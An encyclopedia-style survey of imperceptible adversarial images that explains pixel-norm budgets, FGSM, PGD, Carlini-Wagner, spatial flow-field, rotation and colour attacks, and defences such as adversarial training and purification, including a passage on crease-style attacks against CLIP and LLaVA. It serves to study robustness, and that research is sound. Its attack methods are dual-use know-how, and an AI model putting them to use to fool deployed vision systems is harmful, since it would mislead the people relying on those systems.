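# Imperceptible adversarial images beyond pixel norms

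## Adversarial images and how the size of a change is measured

An adversarial image is a picture altered so that an image classifier mislabels it but a person still sees the original object. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such images for deep neural networks and named them "adversarial examples". They started from photographs that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change to each that would make the network label it "ostrich". The altered photographs were hard to tell from the originals. The average distortion across 64 of them was about 0.0065 on a scale where 1 is the difference between black and white, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

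A search for the smallest change needs a measure of size. Szegedy and colleagues used the Euclidean distance between the pixel values of the original and altered images, and most later work has used that distance or a similar one. These measures are called pixel norms. Other researchers have tried to keep changes unobtrusive by moving pixels instead of changing their values, shifting colours, limiting a distance modelled on human vision, or editing the image with a generative model (a network that produces images). The choice of measure reflects a disagreement about which altered images a classifier should get right.

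### Classifiers and attackers

A neural network classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 numbers, and a colour image of the same size has 3,072 because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and papers usually rescale it to between 0 and 1. The network turns the list into one raw score per class, called a logit, and labels the image with the highest-scoring class. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, which people read as probabilities. Most attacks rely on the gradient, which is calculated by working backwards through the network and gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change would increase the network's error.

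Whether an attack counts as a success depends on what the attacker wants, knows and may do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call the stated assumptions about these a threat model, and argue that nobody can properly test a claim of robustness without one. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one, such as "ostrich". An attacker with white-box access has the whole network and all its parameters. An attacker with black-box access lacks these, though some threat models allow queries to the network.

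Keeping a network secret gives it limited protection. Szegedy and colleagues found that many images made against one network also fool others, including networks trained on entirely different pictures, so an attacker can develop images on a substitute network and use them against the secret one. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence, a rule that cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle.

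A threat model also limits how the attacker may change the image. Without a limit, the attacker could paste an ostrich over the panda, and the classifier would be right to change its label. The usual limit is D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, D is some measure of the difference between them, and ε, the budget, is the largest difference allowed. As Carlini and colleagues explain, this limit assumes that a change small under D doesn't alter the image's true class.

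### Pixel norms and the budget of 8/255

In most work D is a pixel norm. The survey by Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, puts the share of norm-bounded attacks at an "overwhelming majority" of those that add a signal to the image. Write δ for the list of differences x′ − x, with entries δ₁ to δₙ. The ℓp norm is then

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

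With p = 2 this is the Euclidean distance, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²). As p goes to infinity, the largest entry dominates, and the ℓ∞ norm is max(|δ₁|, …, |δₙ|). The formula is undefined at p = 0, so by convention the ℓ0 "norm" is the number of nonzero entries. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) counts whole pixels instead, so a pixel whose red, green and blue values all change adds 1 to the total, not 3.

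Suppose one change to a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels brightens one pixel by 3 levels out of 255, darkens another by 4, and brightens a third by 12. Its ℓ0 norm is 3, its ℓ2 norm is √(9 + 16 + 144) = 13 levels, or 0.051 on the scale from 0 to 1, and its ℓ∞ norm is 12 levels, or 0.047. A second change to the same original image alters every pixel by 8 levels. Its ℓ0 norm is 1,024, its ℓ2 norm is 256 levels, or about 1.0, and its ℓ∞ norm is 8 levels, or 0.031. The second change is smaller than the first by the ℓ∞ norm but much larger by the other two.

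Eight levels is the most common budget in the field. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard of robust classifiers with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, and for CIFAR-100, its hundred-class counterpart. Under this budget, an attacker can change a red value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, and can change every other colour value in the image by up to eight levels at the same time. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the budget is 4/255. The leaderboard also has an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for the small images. This is much tighter, since changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74.

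Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue for the ℓ∞ norm on the grounds that an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255, so a classifier should not respond differently when every pixel changes by less than that. This argument covers only changes below 1/255, but the standard budget is 8/255. Croce and colleagues take the larger figure from earlier work, which chose it so that the true label should stay the same. It may not always do so. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate from a small test with people that about a tenth of CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255 no longer fit their label. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that simple detection programs catch nearly all changes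 of this size made by the leaderboard's own attack, though this does not show that a person would notice them.

### Three attacks and one defence

Goodfellow and colleagues also supplied the simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Let L be the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and y the correct label. The attack takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

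In the attack by Goodfellow and colleagues, every pixel value moves by exactly ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. They explain why such a crude step works by starting with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m, then shifting n inputs by ε in the harmful direction changes the output by εmn. The ℓ∞ norm of the change remains ε however many inputs there are, so in an image with thousands of values, many invisible changes add up to a large change in the output. They argue that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

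Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, usually from a random starting point within the budget. After each step of size α it pulls any value that has strayed outside the budget back to the edge:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Proj(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y))).

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much the starting point matters by restarting the attack 100,000 times on each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that no attack that uses only gradients would do much better, though they allowed that rare points with higher loss might exist.

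Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round. Their attack has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that reaches a chosen target label t, by minimising

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ).

The first term is the size of the change. The second, f, is the gap between the highest logit of any other class and the logit of t. In the basic version, f is zero once t has the highest logit, which leaves only the size term to reduce. A search over the constant c finds the lowest value at which the attack still succeeds, and a change of variables keeps every pixel within the valid range. In one extreme case on ImageNet, the attack changed the label by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of one level out of 255. Because size and misclassification are separate terms, another measure of size can replace the first term without changing the second.

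The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images with their correct labels attached. Goodfellow and colleagues made it practical with FGSM. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it cut a network's error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that this can be hollow: at larger budgets, networks trained on FGSM images learned to cope with those images and showed no resistance to PGD. They restated the aim as a contest between two optimisers,

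min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's parameters and S for the set of changes the threat model allows. The attacker solves the inner problem, approximately, with PGD. The trainer then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the images that result. On CIFAR-10, with seven steps of two levels each inside a budget of eight, this produced a network with 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Ordinary training of the same kind of network gave 95.2% on clean images.

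Accuracy under attack, called robust accuracy, is only an upper bound, because a better attack may lower it. RobustBench therefore uses AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, each applied to the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Models have become much more robust by this test, but they still misclassify many attacked images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) tallied 186 adversarially trained models from the leaderboard. The most robust on CIFAR-10 reaches 75.28% accuracy under attack and 93.6% on clean images, where the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5%. All 186 models were scored under an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget, although S in the formula above can be any set of changes.

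### A shift of one pixel

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* that a picture shifted by one pixel can be far from the original in ℓ2 distance and still look the same to people. The most extreme case is an image of alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide. Shifting it one pixel to the right, with the pattern continuing at the left edge, turns every black column white and every white column black. Each pixel changes by the full range, but a viewer sees the same stripes.

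| Change to a 32 × 32 greyscale image | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pixels, by 3, 4 and 12 levels | 3 | 0.051 | 0.047 |
| Every pixel, by 8 levels | 1,024 | 1.0 | 0.031 |
| Stripes, shifted by one pixel | 1,024 | 32 | 1 |

The shifted picture is the exact negative of the original, and no image of that size is farther from the original by any of the three norms. Raising the budget enough to include the shifted picture would not help. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no classifier could label. The shifted stripes need an ℓ∞ budget of 1, so any budget large enough to include them also includes the grey image.

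Shifting a photograph changes its pixel values less than shifting stripes does, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph mostly resemble each other. The largest changes are along edges and in fine texture. In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) points out that slight rotations can also have a large norm while mattering little to a viewer. He adds that a change with a small norm can matter a great deal, for instance if it removes a few important edges, because the norm weighs all pixels alike. A test that limits changes by their norm can therefore leave out harmless ones such as the shift, so a model can score well and still fail on them. The test can also include changes that really alter the picture, and then mark a model wrong for an answer that a person might share. Carlini and Wagner, who built their attacks on these norms, conceded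 that "no distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity."

### What "imperceptible" can mean

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "imperceptible", which authors use for three different demands. The strictest is that nobody notices the change even with the original alongside. Szegedy and colleagues meant roughly this, and theoretical work still uses the word's strict sense. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, describes pairs of images that look identical to the human eye.

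A looser standard is that a viewer who sees only the altered image would take it for an unmodified one. A red car recoloured blue would meet this standard, but a clear sky covered in coloured speckle would not. Xiao and colleagues rely on this standard when they say that people hardly notice the smooth bending of their digits, because handwriting already varies in much the same way.

Some authors require only that the object keep its label, so a viewer may easily notice that a picture of a cat has been altered, as long as it still shows a cat. Borji defines an adversarial example as an image whose true label is unchanged but which the classifier now gets wrong. Croce and colleagues also refer to the label when they explain how the standard budgets came about, and they don't mention whether the change is visible.

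If people cannot tell a changed image from the original side by side, the changed image will also look unmodified on its own and keep its label, provided the original did. Looking unmodified and keeping the label are separate demands, and neither implies the other. A flawless photograph of a dog looks unmodified but does not keep the label of a cat picture, while a cat with purple fur keeps its label but looks edited. An experiment in which people name the object correctly therefore supports a claim about labels, but does not show whether they noticed anything odd. The alternatives to pixel norms meet different demands. A distance modelled on human vision suits side-by-side comparison, moved pixels and generated edits are mostly meant to look unmodified on their own, and strong colour shifts may keep only the label.

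Researchers have responded in four ways. Some keep the pixel norm. Carlini and colleagues grant that it matches real threats poorly but value its exact definition, and Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, defend it as a minimal requirement for models in security-critical use. Others, including Xiao and colleagues, allow one structured family of changes, such as smooth displacements, and limit the size of the change within that family. A third group keeps the form D(x, x′) ≤ ε but looks for a better D, a perceptual distance, which Mądry and colleagues called an important research direction in 2017. The most radical position, close to Borji's, is to drop the numerical bound and let people judge whether the picture still shows the same thing, but an attack program then cannot check by itself whether a change is allowed.

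## Moving pixels: spatially transformed images

The colours in a photograph depend on the lighting and material of each point in the scene, and on where that point appears in the frame. Xiao and colleagues observe that earlier attacks changed only brightness and colour and left the geometry alone. Their attack, stAdv, keeps the original colours but moves them slightly, so that an outline bends or a pen stroke thickens.

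They expect bending an image to look more natural than changing its pixel values directly. Direct changes can leave speckle, which stands out on a plain background, while bending keeps a plain background plain. They also draw on research into generating new views of an object from a single picture, where programs that moved existing pixels had produced more realistic results than programs that calculated new pixel values from scratch.

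### One displacement for each pixel

stAdv gives every pixel of the new image a pair of numbers, Δu and Δv, which say how far across and how far down to look in the original for its colour. The complete list of pairs is the flow field. A pixel at position (u′, v′) in the new image takes its colour from the position

(u, v) = (u′ + Δu, v′ + Δv)

in the original. The displacements run backwards, from the new image to the old one, so every new pixel gets exactly one colour. If they ran forwards, some pixels might receive several colours and others none. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels the attacker adjusts 2,048 numbers, compared with 3,072 in an attack on the pixel values.

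Most displacements are not whole numbers, so (u, v) usually falls between pixels. Bilinear interpolation then mixes the four pixels around that point:

x′(i) = sum over q of [ x(q) · (1 − |u − u(q)|) · (1 − |v − v(q)|) ].

Here x′(i) is the new value of pixel i, q runs over the four surrounding pixels, and x(q) and (u(q), v(q)) are their values and positions. The four weights add up to 1, and nearer pixels get larger weights. Each new colour is therefore a blend of colours already close by, so the attack cannot put a red dot in a clear sky. The formula also lets the attacker calculate a gradient for the displacements instead of the pixel values.

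Small displacements can change pixel values a great deal. Suppose the left half of a picture is black (0) and the right half white (1), and the last black pixel in a row takes its colour from a point 0.1 pixel to the right. Its new value is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels out of 255. That is roughly three times the usual budget of 8/255, which would allow a shift of only about 0.03 pixel. A pixel ten columns inside the white half could move by several pixels and stay exactly as white.

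### A penalty on uneven movement

To choose the flow field, stAdv minimises

L_adv + τ · L_flow.

The first term, which makes the network give the wrong answer, is the logit gap from Carlini and Wagner's attack. (It has a constant for demanding that the target class lead by a wider margin, which Xiao and colleagues set to zero.) The second term replaces Carlini and Wagner's pixel norm with a penalty called total variation:

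L_flow = sum over all pixels p and their neighbours q of √( (Δu(p) − Δu(q))² + (Δv(p) − Δv(q))² ).

The penalty compares each pixel's displacement with those of its neighbours. If every pixel moves five places to the left, the penalty is zero. If a single pixel in the middle of the image moves by 0.1 and the rest stay put, its displacement differs by 0.1 from that of each of its four neighbours. The penalty adds up these differences, counting each pair twice, so it is 0.8. Turning a 32-by-32 image by one degree gives a penalty of about 69, though no pixel moves by more than 0.4. The penalty limits how unevenly pixels move, which prevents jagged tears, but it does not limit how far they move. A low penalty therefore does not guarantee that the new picture is close to the old one.

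The weight τ sets the balance between the two terms. Xiao and colleagues used 0.05 in their main experiments. For another set of images, they searched between 0.0005 and 0.05 for the value that fooled the network with the least deformation. They solved the problem with L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that takes better steps than plain gradient descent by using recent gradients to estimate how the objective curves.

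The attack almost always worked against undefended networks. Each attempt had to make the network output a specific wrong label, and this succeeded for 99.95%, 99.98% and 100% of MNIST images on three different networks. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded for 99.56% of images on a network with 0.47 million parameters and 98.84% on one with 46 million. Networks trained on pixel noise were harder to fool but still clearly vulnerable.

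### How far the pixels move

These success rates are hard to interpret without a limit on distortion, because an attack that can distort an image without limit should nearly always succeed. Xiao and colleagues argue from examples and a user study that the distortion is hard to see. They also report average flow sizes, but without a unit. The unit is probably not pixels, because the figure for ImageNet-style photographs is 0.0002, and a shift of that many pixels would change a value by at most about a twentieth of a brightness level. If the figures are fractions of the image's width, typical displacements were about 0.06 pixels on those photographs, 0.09 on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on MNIST.

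Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, give clearer measurements. They define the size of a deformation as the longest distance that any pixel moves, and they count an attack as successful only if that distance is at most three pixels. Their algorithm adapts DeepFool, an earlier attack that treats the network as if it were linear and takes the smallest step that would then change the label. Let G be the logit of a rival class minus the logit of the correct class, which is negative at the start. Let D(s) be the rate at which G changes as pixel s moves. The smallest flow field that would bring G up to zero, if the network really were linear, moves pixel s by

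−G · D(s) / (sum over all pixels r of |D(r)|²).

"Smallest" here refers to the sum of squared displacements. ADef smooths this field with a Gaussian filter (a weighted average over nearby pixels), deforms the picture, and repeats the calculation until the label changes. This took four to seven rounds on average.

| Network attacked by ADef | Success rate | Longest displacement, in pixels | ℓ∞ norm of the change |
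|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, network A | 99.85% | 1.20 | 0.75 |
| MNIST, network B | 99.51% | 1.08 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 98.94% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 99.78% | 0.56 | 0.19 |

The last two columns are averages over the successful attacks. On ImageNet, with pictures over 200 pixels wide, the largest shift was typically not much more than half a pixel. Yet the largest change in pixel value was around 50 brightness levels, more than ten times the ImageNet budget of 4/255. A pixel-norm test would rule out nearly all of these images, although the ones Alaifari and colleagues print are hard to tell from the originals.

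The MNIST results are less convincing. The images are only 28 pixels wide, so a displacement of more than one pixel can reshape a stroke. Alaifari and colleagues point out that some of their digits took on features of the target class. The top of one 4, for example, curved over, making the digit look more like a 9. If a person might also read the digit as a 9, the network's classification isn't clearly wrong.

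The distance pixels move is also an imperfect measure of how visible the change is. When Alaifari and colleagues smoothed the flow fields more heavily, the attack needed longer displacements, and its success rate on Inception-v3 fell from 99% to 68%. They suspect that the three-pixel limit is too strict for very smooth fields, which can move pixels further without visibly distorting the image.

In *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2020) instead capped the root-mean-square difference between neighbouring pixels' displacements at 0.1. They wanted one flow field that would fool a network on almost any picture, and they objected that the weight τ in stAdv gives no clear measure of distortion. They interpret the cap as a limit on how far each pixel can move, which is too strong. The average can stay under 0.1 while some neighbours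 differ by more, and shifting the whole picture does not increase it.

With a budget above 0.1, the distortion became noticeable in pictures with straight lines, which turned into curves, while other pictures still looked untouched. The flow field also worked well with ordinary pixel noise. With noise of at most 0.04 per value, adding the field raised the share of ImageNet pictures that fooled the network GoogLeNet from 90.60% to 97.82%.

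### Why the movement gathers at edges

Xiao and colleagues drew their flow fields as arrows and found most of the movement along outlines. In a 0 that the network classified as a 2, the arrows followed the stroke. In a photograph of a mountain bike, nearly 90% of the movement was on the bike, although other objects were in view. The target label ("goldfish", "Maltese dog" or "tabby cat") affected only the directions of the arrows. Xiao and colleagues concluded that object boundaries play an important role in misleading classifiers. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern and drew a similar conclusion.

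The mathematics of *ADef* suggests a simpler explanation. By the chain rule, the effect of moving a pixel is how strongly the network responds to that pixel's value multiplied by how steeply the picture's brightness or colour changes there. In a flat area the second factor is zero, so moving pixels has no effect, however much the network relies on them. The movement would therefore concentrate at edges even if the network gave edges no special weight. The bike is better evidence, because the background also had edges and the attack mostly left them in place.

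### Moving only the colour

People notice distortions in brightness more readily than distortions in colour, which is why image and video compression discards more colour detail than brightness detail. Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021) used this difference to design the attack in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*. They split a picture into a brightness channel (Y) and two colour channels (U and V), left Y unchanged, and applied a flow field to U and V. The colours shift slightly but the shapes don't bend, so the attack needs no penalty for uneven movement. In a stricter version, each colour moves less than one pixel in either direction.

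Aydin and colleagues compared attacks using LPIPS, which measures the distance between a neural network's internal responses to two pictures and is meant to match human judgement. Lower values mean more similar pictures.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: success | CIFAR-10: LPIPS | Larger photographs: success | Larger photographs: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour shift | 98.1% | 0.009 | 96.1% | 0.009 |
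| Colour shift, under one pixel | 88.8% | 0.006 | 86.8% | 0.008 |
| stAdv | 97.3% | 0.021 | 98.8% | 0.021 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 100% | 0.006 | 100% | 0.013 |

Colour shifts produced less than half of stAdv's LPIPS distance at a similar success rate. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which minimises an ordinary pixel norm, also scored better than stAdv on both sets of pictures. This counts against the idea that moving pixels is inherently less conspicuous than changing their values. Xiao and colleagues had found stAdv's pictures more realistic than those of pixel attacks, but they gave the pixel attacks a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, nearly a third of the range from black to white. Carlini and Wagner's attack is a harder comparison because it searches for the smallest possible change. LPIPS only models human vision, though, so it can't settle how the pictures look to people.

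The colour attack needs images with enough colour, so Aydin and colleagues left out the 1,467 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images that were too grey. A defender could remove the attack completely by converting every picture to greyscale, because the attack never changes the Y channel. But the conversion lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 93.7% to 86.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.6% to 79.5% on the larger photographs.

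### Blurring the picture first

Blurring is another defence that takes little computation. Xiao and colleagues replaced each pixel of their attacked images with the average of the 3-by-3 block around it. On CIFAR-10, this brought accuracy back to 45% for the smaller network and 50% for the larger one. They reported around 70% for images attacked with FGSM and around 80% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. The difference is probably because pixel noise often changes sign from one pixel to the next, so averaging cancels much of it, whereas a bent outline is still bent after blurring.

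On MNIST the difference was smaller. Blurring restored accuracy to 59%, 64% and 80% on the three networks, and the last of these matches the figure for Carlini and Wagner's attack. The defence failed against an attacker who knew about it. Xiao and colleagues added the averaging step to the front of the network, attacked the combination, and succeeded nearly every time. Carlini and Wagner had found the same for their own attack.

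### Rotations and shifts

A flow field has thousands of adjustable numbers, and stAdv needs access to the network's gradients to set them. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, showed that three numbers are often enough. Their attack rotates the picture by an angle θ about its centre and then shifts it by δu and δv, so that a pixel at (u, v) moves to

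u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv.

They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of up to roughly a tenth of the image's width, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. An attacker only has to choose an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift, so they can try a grid of combinations. The grid in these experiments had 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, or 775 combinations. They compared this exhaustive search with random guesses and with 200 steps of gradient-based search.

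| Accuracy of an ordinary network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random rotation and shift | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Worst of ten random tries | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Full grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps reduced accuracy about as much as a single randomly chosen rotation and shift. To find out why, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift. They found many low peaks where a gradient search gets stuck, and on MNIST they also found large flat areas with no slope to follow. The similar final losses that Mądry and colleagues found with pixel noise therefore don't show that gradient attacks are reliable for rotations, and surviving only gradient-based rotation attacks is weak evidence that a defence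 works.

Rotation pushes the corners of a picture out of the frame, and the network might fail simply because they are missing. To check this, Engstrom and colleagues placed each picture on a larger black canvas so that nothing was lost, and trained networks on these padded pictures. The grid search still cut accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

These attacks are easier to notice than stAdv. A photograph turned by 30 degrees, with black wedges at its corners, still shows the same object, but it has obviously been altered. Shifts alone are harder to notice but reduce accuracy less. The worst shift on the grid left accuracy at 66% on CIFAR-10 and 60% on ImageNet. Accuracy can also fall without an attacker, because cameras tilt and objects sit off-centre. One random rotation and shift was enough to lower the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by more than 30 percentage points.

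Training on randomly rotated and shifted pictures raised accuracy under the grid search from 3% to 59% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it added less than two points and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by ten. Engstrom and colleagues did better by trying ten random transformations of each training picture and training on the one the network handled worst, which made training about six times slower. They then had the network classify several randomly transformed copies of each test picture and take a majority vote. With both measures, accuracy under the grid search reached 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

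### Attacks on newer models

Spatial changes are still a minor part of robustness testing. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), a survey of large general-purpose image models, concludes that defence research considers only a limited range of attacks and recommends adding spatially distorted inputs. Existing results for newer models show the same weakness.

*Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tested vision transformers, which have replaced older networks in many systems, on shifted ImageNet photographs. One test moved the crop window, as if the camera had turned slightly, and another shifted the picture by fractions of a pixel. A transformer redesigned to respond consistently to fractional shifts was more robust in both tests than four standard designs, although it was not designed for these particular shifts.

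Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, gave the flow-field attack the explicit limit on displacement that stAdv lacks. The limit was 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 pixels on GTSRB, a set of small traffic-sign pictures. They also smoothed the field to make the images look natural. The accuracy of undefended networks fell from 96.7% to zero on CIFAR-10 and from 95.1% to 1.6% on GTSRB. Adversarial training on flow-field attacks raised accuracy to only 14% and 20%, respectively. The CIFAR-10 limit is loose, at almost a tenth of the picture's width, so the GTSRB result is stronger evidence.

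Nan and colleagues' defence is designed to undo the deformation. It builds on purification, in which a diffusion model (a generative model trained to remove noise) cleans up a picture before it reaches the classifier. Ordinary purification makes the picture more plausible while keeping its pixel values close to the original's, which suits added noise but not displaced pixels. Nan and colleagues instead search jointly for a clean picture and a flow field that reproduce the attacked picture when the field is applied to the clean one. They minimise the sum of three terms: how implausible the clean picture is, how large the field is, and how far the reproduction is from the attacked picture.

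This raised accuracy under attack to 48% on CIFAR-10 and 51% on the traffic signs, about twice what the best ordinary purification method achieved. But the defender has to know in advance that the attacker is moving pixels. A version that also allowed for blur, pasted patches and added noise reached 25% and 37%.

Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Surfaces Lie*, attacked models that connect pictures with language. They imitated creases in cloth or paper by adding ripples of three sizes to form an uneven surface, then moved each pixel according to the surface's slope there. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and mutates the best candidates, adjusted the ripples using only the model's output scores, with at most 350 trials per picture. The targets were four versions of CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by matching it to written labels. Their accuracy on 300 everyday photographs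 fell from 93–98% to 42–66%. The same pictures also caused errors in models not used in the search. LLaVA-1.5, which answers questions about images, fell from 68% correct answers to 45%.

Displacement may not be responsible for all of this, because the attack also changes the brightness of each pixel to imitate shading. The permitted settings multiply pixel values by between 0.4 and 1.2. Hu and colleagues call this change mild, but the lowest setting removes 60% of a pixel's value. The brightness change may also help explain why the creased pictures looked less natural to GPT-4o, the OpenAI model they used as a rater. Its average score for naturalness dropped from 3.65 for the originals to between 2.29 and 2.72 for the creased pictures.

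## Changing colours: from hue shifts to learned recolouring

Aydin and colleagues kept the colours of a photograph but moved them by a pixel or so. Most colour attacks instead change the colours and leave everything in place, for example by turning a red car blue.

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, based the first such attack on "shape bias", the finding from developmental psychology that people naming an unfamiliar object give more weight to its shape than to its size or texture. Hosseini and Poovendran extend this to colour, and conclude that a classifier should also recognise an object in colours it has never seen on it. That is reasonable for CIFAR-10, where none of the ten classes depends on colour. But ImageNet has separate classes for red foxes and grey foxes, and a robot told to fetch the red cup has to know which cup is red. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*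 (2026) deals with the robot problem. To make robot-control models robust to spotlights, it varies the brightness, saturation, contrast and sharpness of the training images, but not the hue. In a task that depended on colour, the robots trained this way never picked up an object of the wrong colour under normal lighting.

### One hue shift for the whole picture

Hosseini and Poovendran drop the limit on the size of the change. Their attacker has to

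find x* such that Ω(x*) = Ω(x) and F(x*) ≠ F(x),

where F is the classifier's label and Ω is what a human sees. No program can compute Ω, so they replace it with a rule that they expect to preserve the object. They describe each pixel by its hue, saturation and value (HSV). Hue is a position on the colour wheel, running from 0 (red) through yellow, green and blue and back to red at 1. Saturation is colourfulness, from 0 for grey to 1 for the purest colour. Value is the largest of the pixel's red, green and blue numbers. The rule is to keep the value and change only the other two.

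Changing hue and saturation separately at each pixel would produce visible noise. The attack therefore uses one hue shift, δ_H, and one saturation shift, δ_S, for the whole picture:

h* = (h + δ_H) mod 1
s* = s + δ_S, cut off at 0 and 1
v* = v.

Large saturation shifts make a picture grey or garish, so Hosseini and Poovendran use random search to look for a solution with a small δ_S, with up to 1,000 trials per image. Hue wraps around the colour wheel, and each trial draws δ_H from the whole circle. It draws δ_S from a range that starts at zero and widens steadily, reaching shifts of up to 0.1 at trial 100 and 0.5 at trial 500. The search stops at the first picture that the network mislabels. The attacker needs only the network's label for each trial, not its gradients or scores.

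An orange-brown pixel with red, green and blue values of (200, 80, 40) becomes green, (40, 200, 80), when its hue moves by a third of the colour circle. Red falls by 160 levels, green rises by 120 and blue by 40, so the ℓ∞ change is 160/255, twenty times the usual budget of 8/255. Also lowering the saturation by 0.3 would give a paler green, (100, 200, 125).

Both greens have the same value as the original pixel, 200, but value is only a rough guide to brightness. The standard greyscale formula gives the orange-brown pixel a brightness of about 111 and the first green about 138. In extreme cases, the rule does not preserve shapes. Pure red (255, 0, 0) and white (255, 255, 255) have the same value, so removing all saturation from a red-and-white sign leaves it blank. The search allows such large shifts only near its end.

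Hosseini and Poovendran's attack reduced the accuracy of VGG16, a widely used convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 from 93.6% to 5.7%. After the first trial, which changes only the hue, the network mislabelled more than 14% of the images. It already mislabelled 6.4% of the unaltered images, so one random shift probably does limited harm, and most of the attack's strength probably comes from repeated tries. When the attack had to produce a particular wrong label, it succeeded 35.4% of the time, or for about three of the nine wrong labels per image.

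The definition requires only that people still recognise the object. Hosseini and Poovendran also wanted the pictures to look natural, but they relied on examples and ran no human study. Later authors disputed that the pictures do. Laidlaw and Feizi, for example, mention green skies and purple grass.

On larger photographs, the attack can easily produce a wrong label, but with only two numbers to adjust, it can rarely reach a chosen one among ImageNet's 1,000. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, measured a targeted success rate of 1.20%. Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), in *ColorFool*, reran the attack on ImageNet and changed the label that ResNet-50, another common network, gave to 89% of the photographs.

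### One function for every colour

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, treat the HSV attack as one member of a larger family. In an ordinary pixel-norm attack, which they call additive, every pixel receives its own change. In a functional attack, the attacker chooses a single function f and applies it to every pixel:

(x₁, …, xₙ) → (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

Each xᵢ is the pixel's whole colour. Pixels that had the same colour before the attack still match afterwards, so flat areas gain no speckle. Laidlaw and Feizi argue that people will therefore overlook larger changes, just as they may not notice that a whole photograph is somewhat darker. The HSV attack uses f(h, s, v) = (h + δ_H, s + δ_S, v).

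Their own attack, ReColorAdv, has a much more flexible f. They lay a grid of points through three-dimensional colour space and store a new colour for each point. For a colour between grid points, they mix the new colours at the eight corners of the surrounding cell, using a three-dimensional version of the interpolation in stAdv. The method resembles a flow field that moves colours through colour space instead of pixels across the picture.

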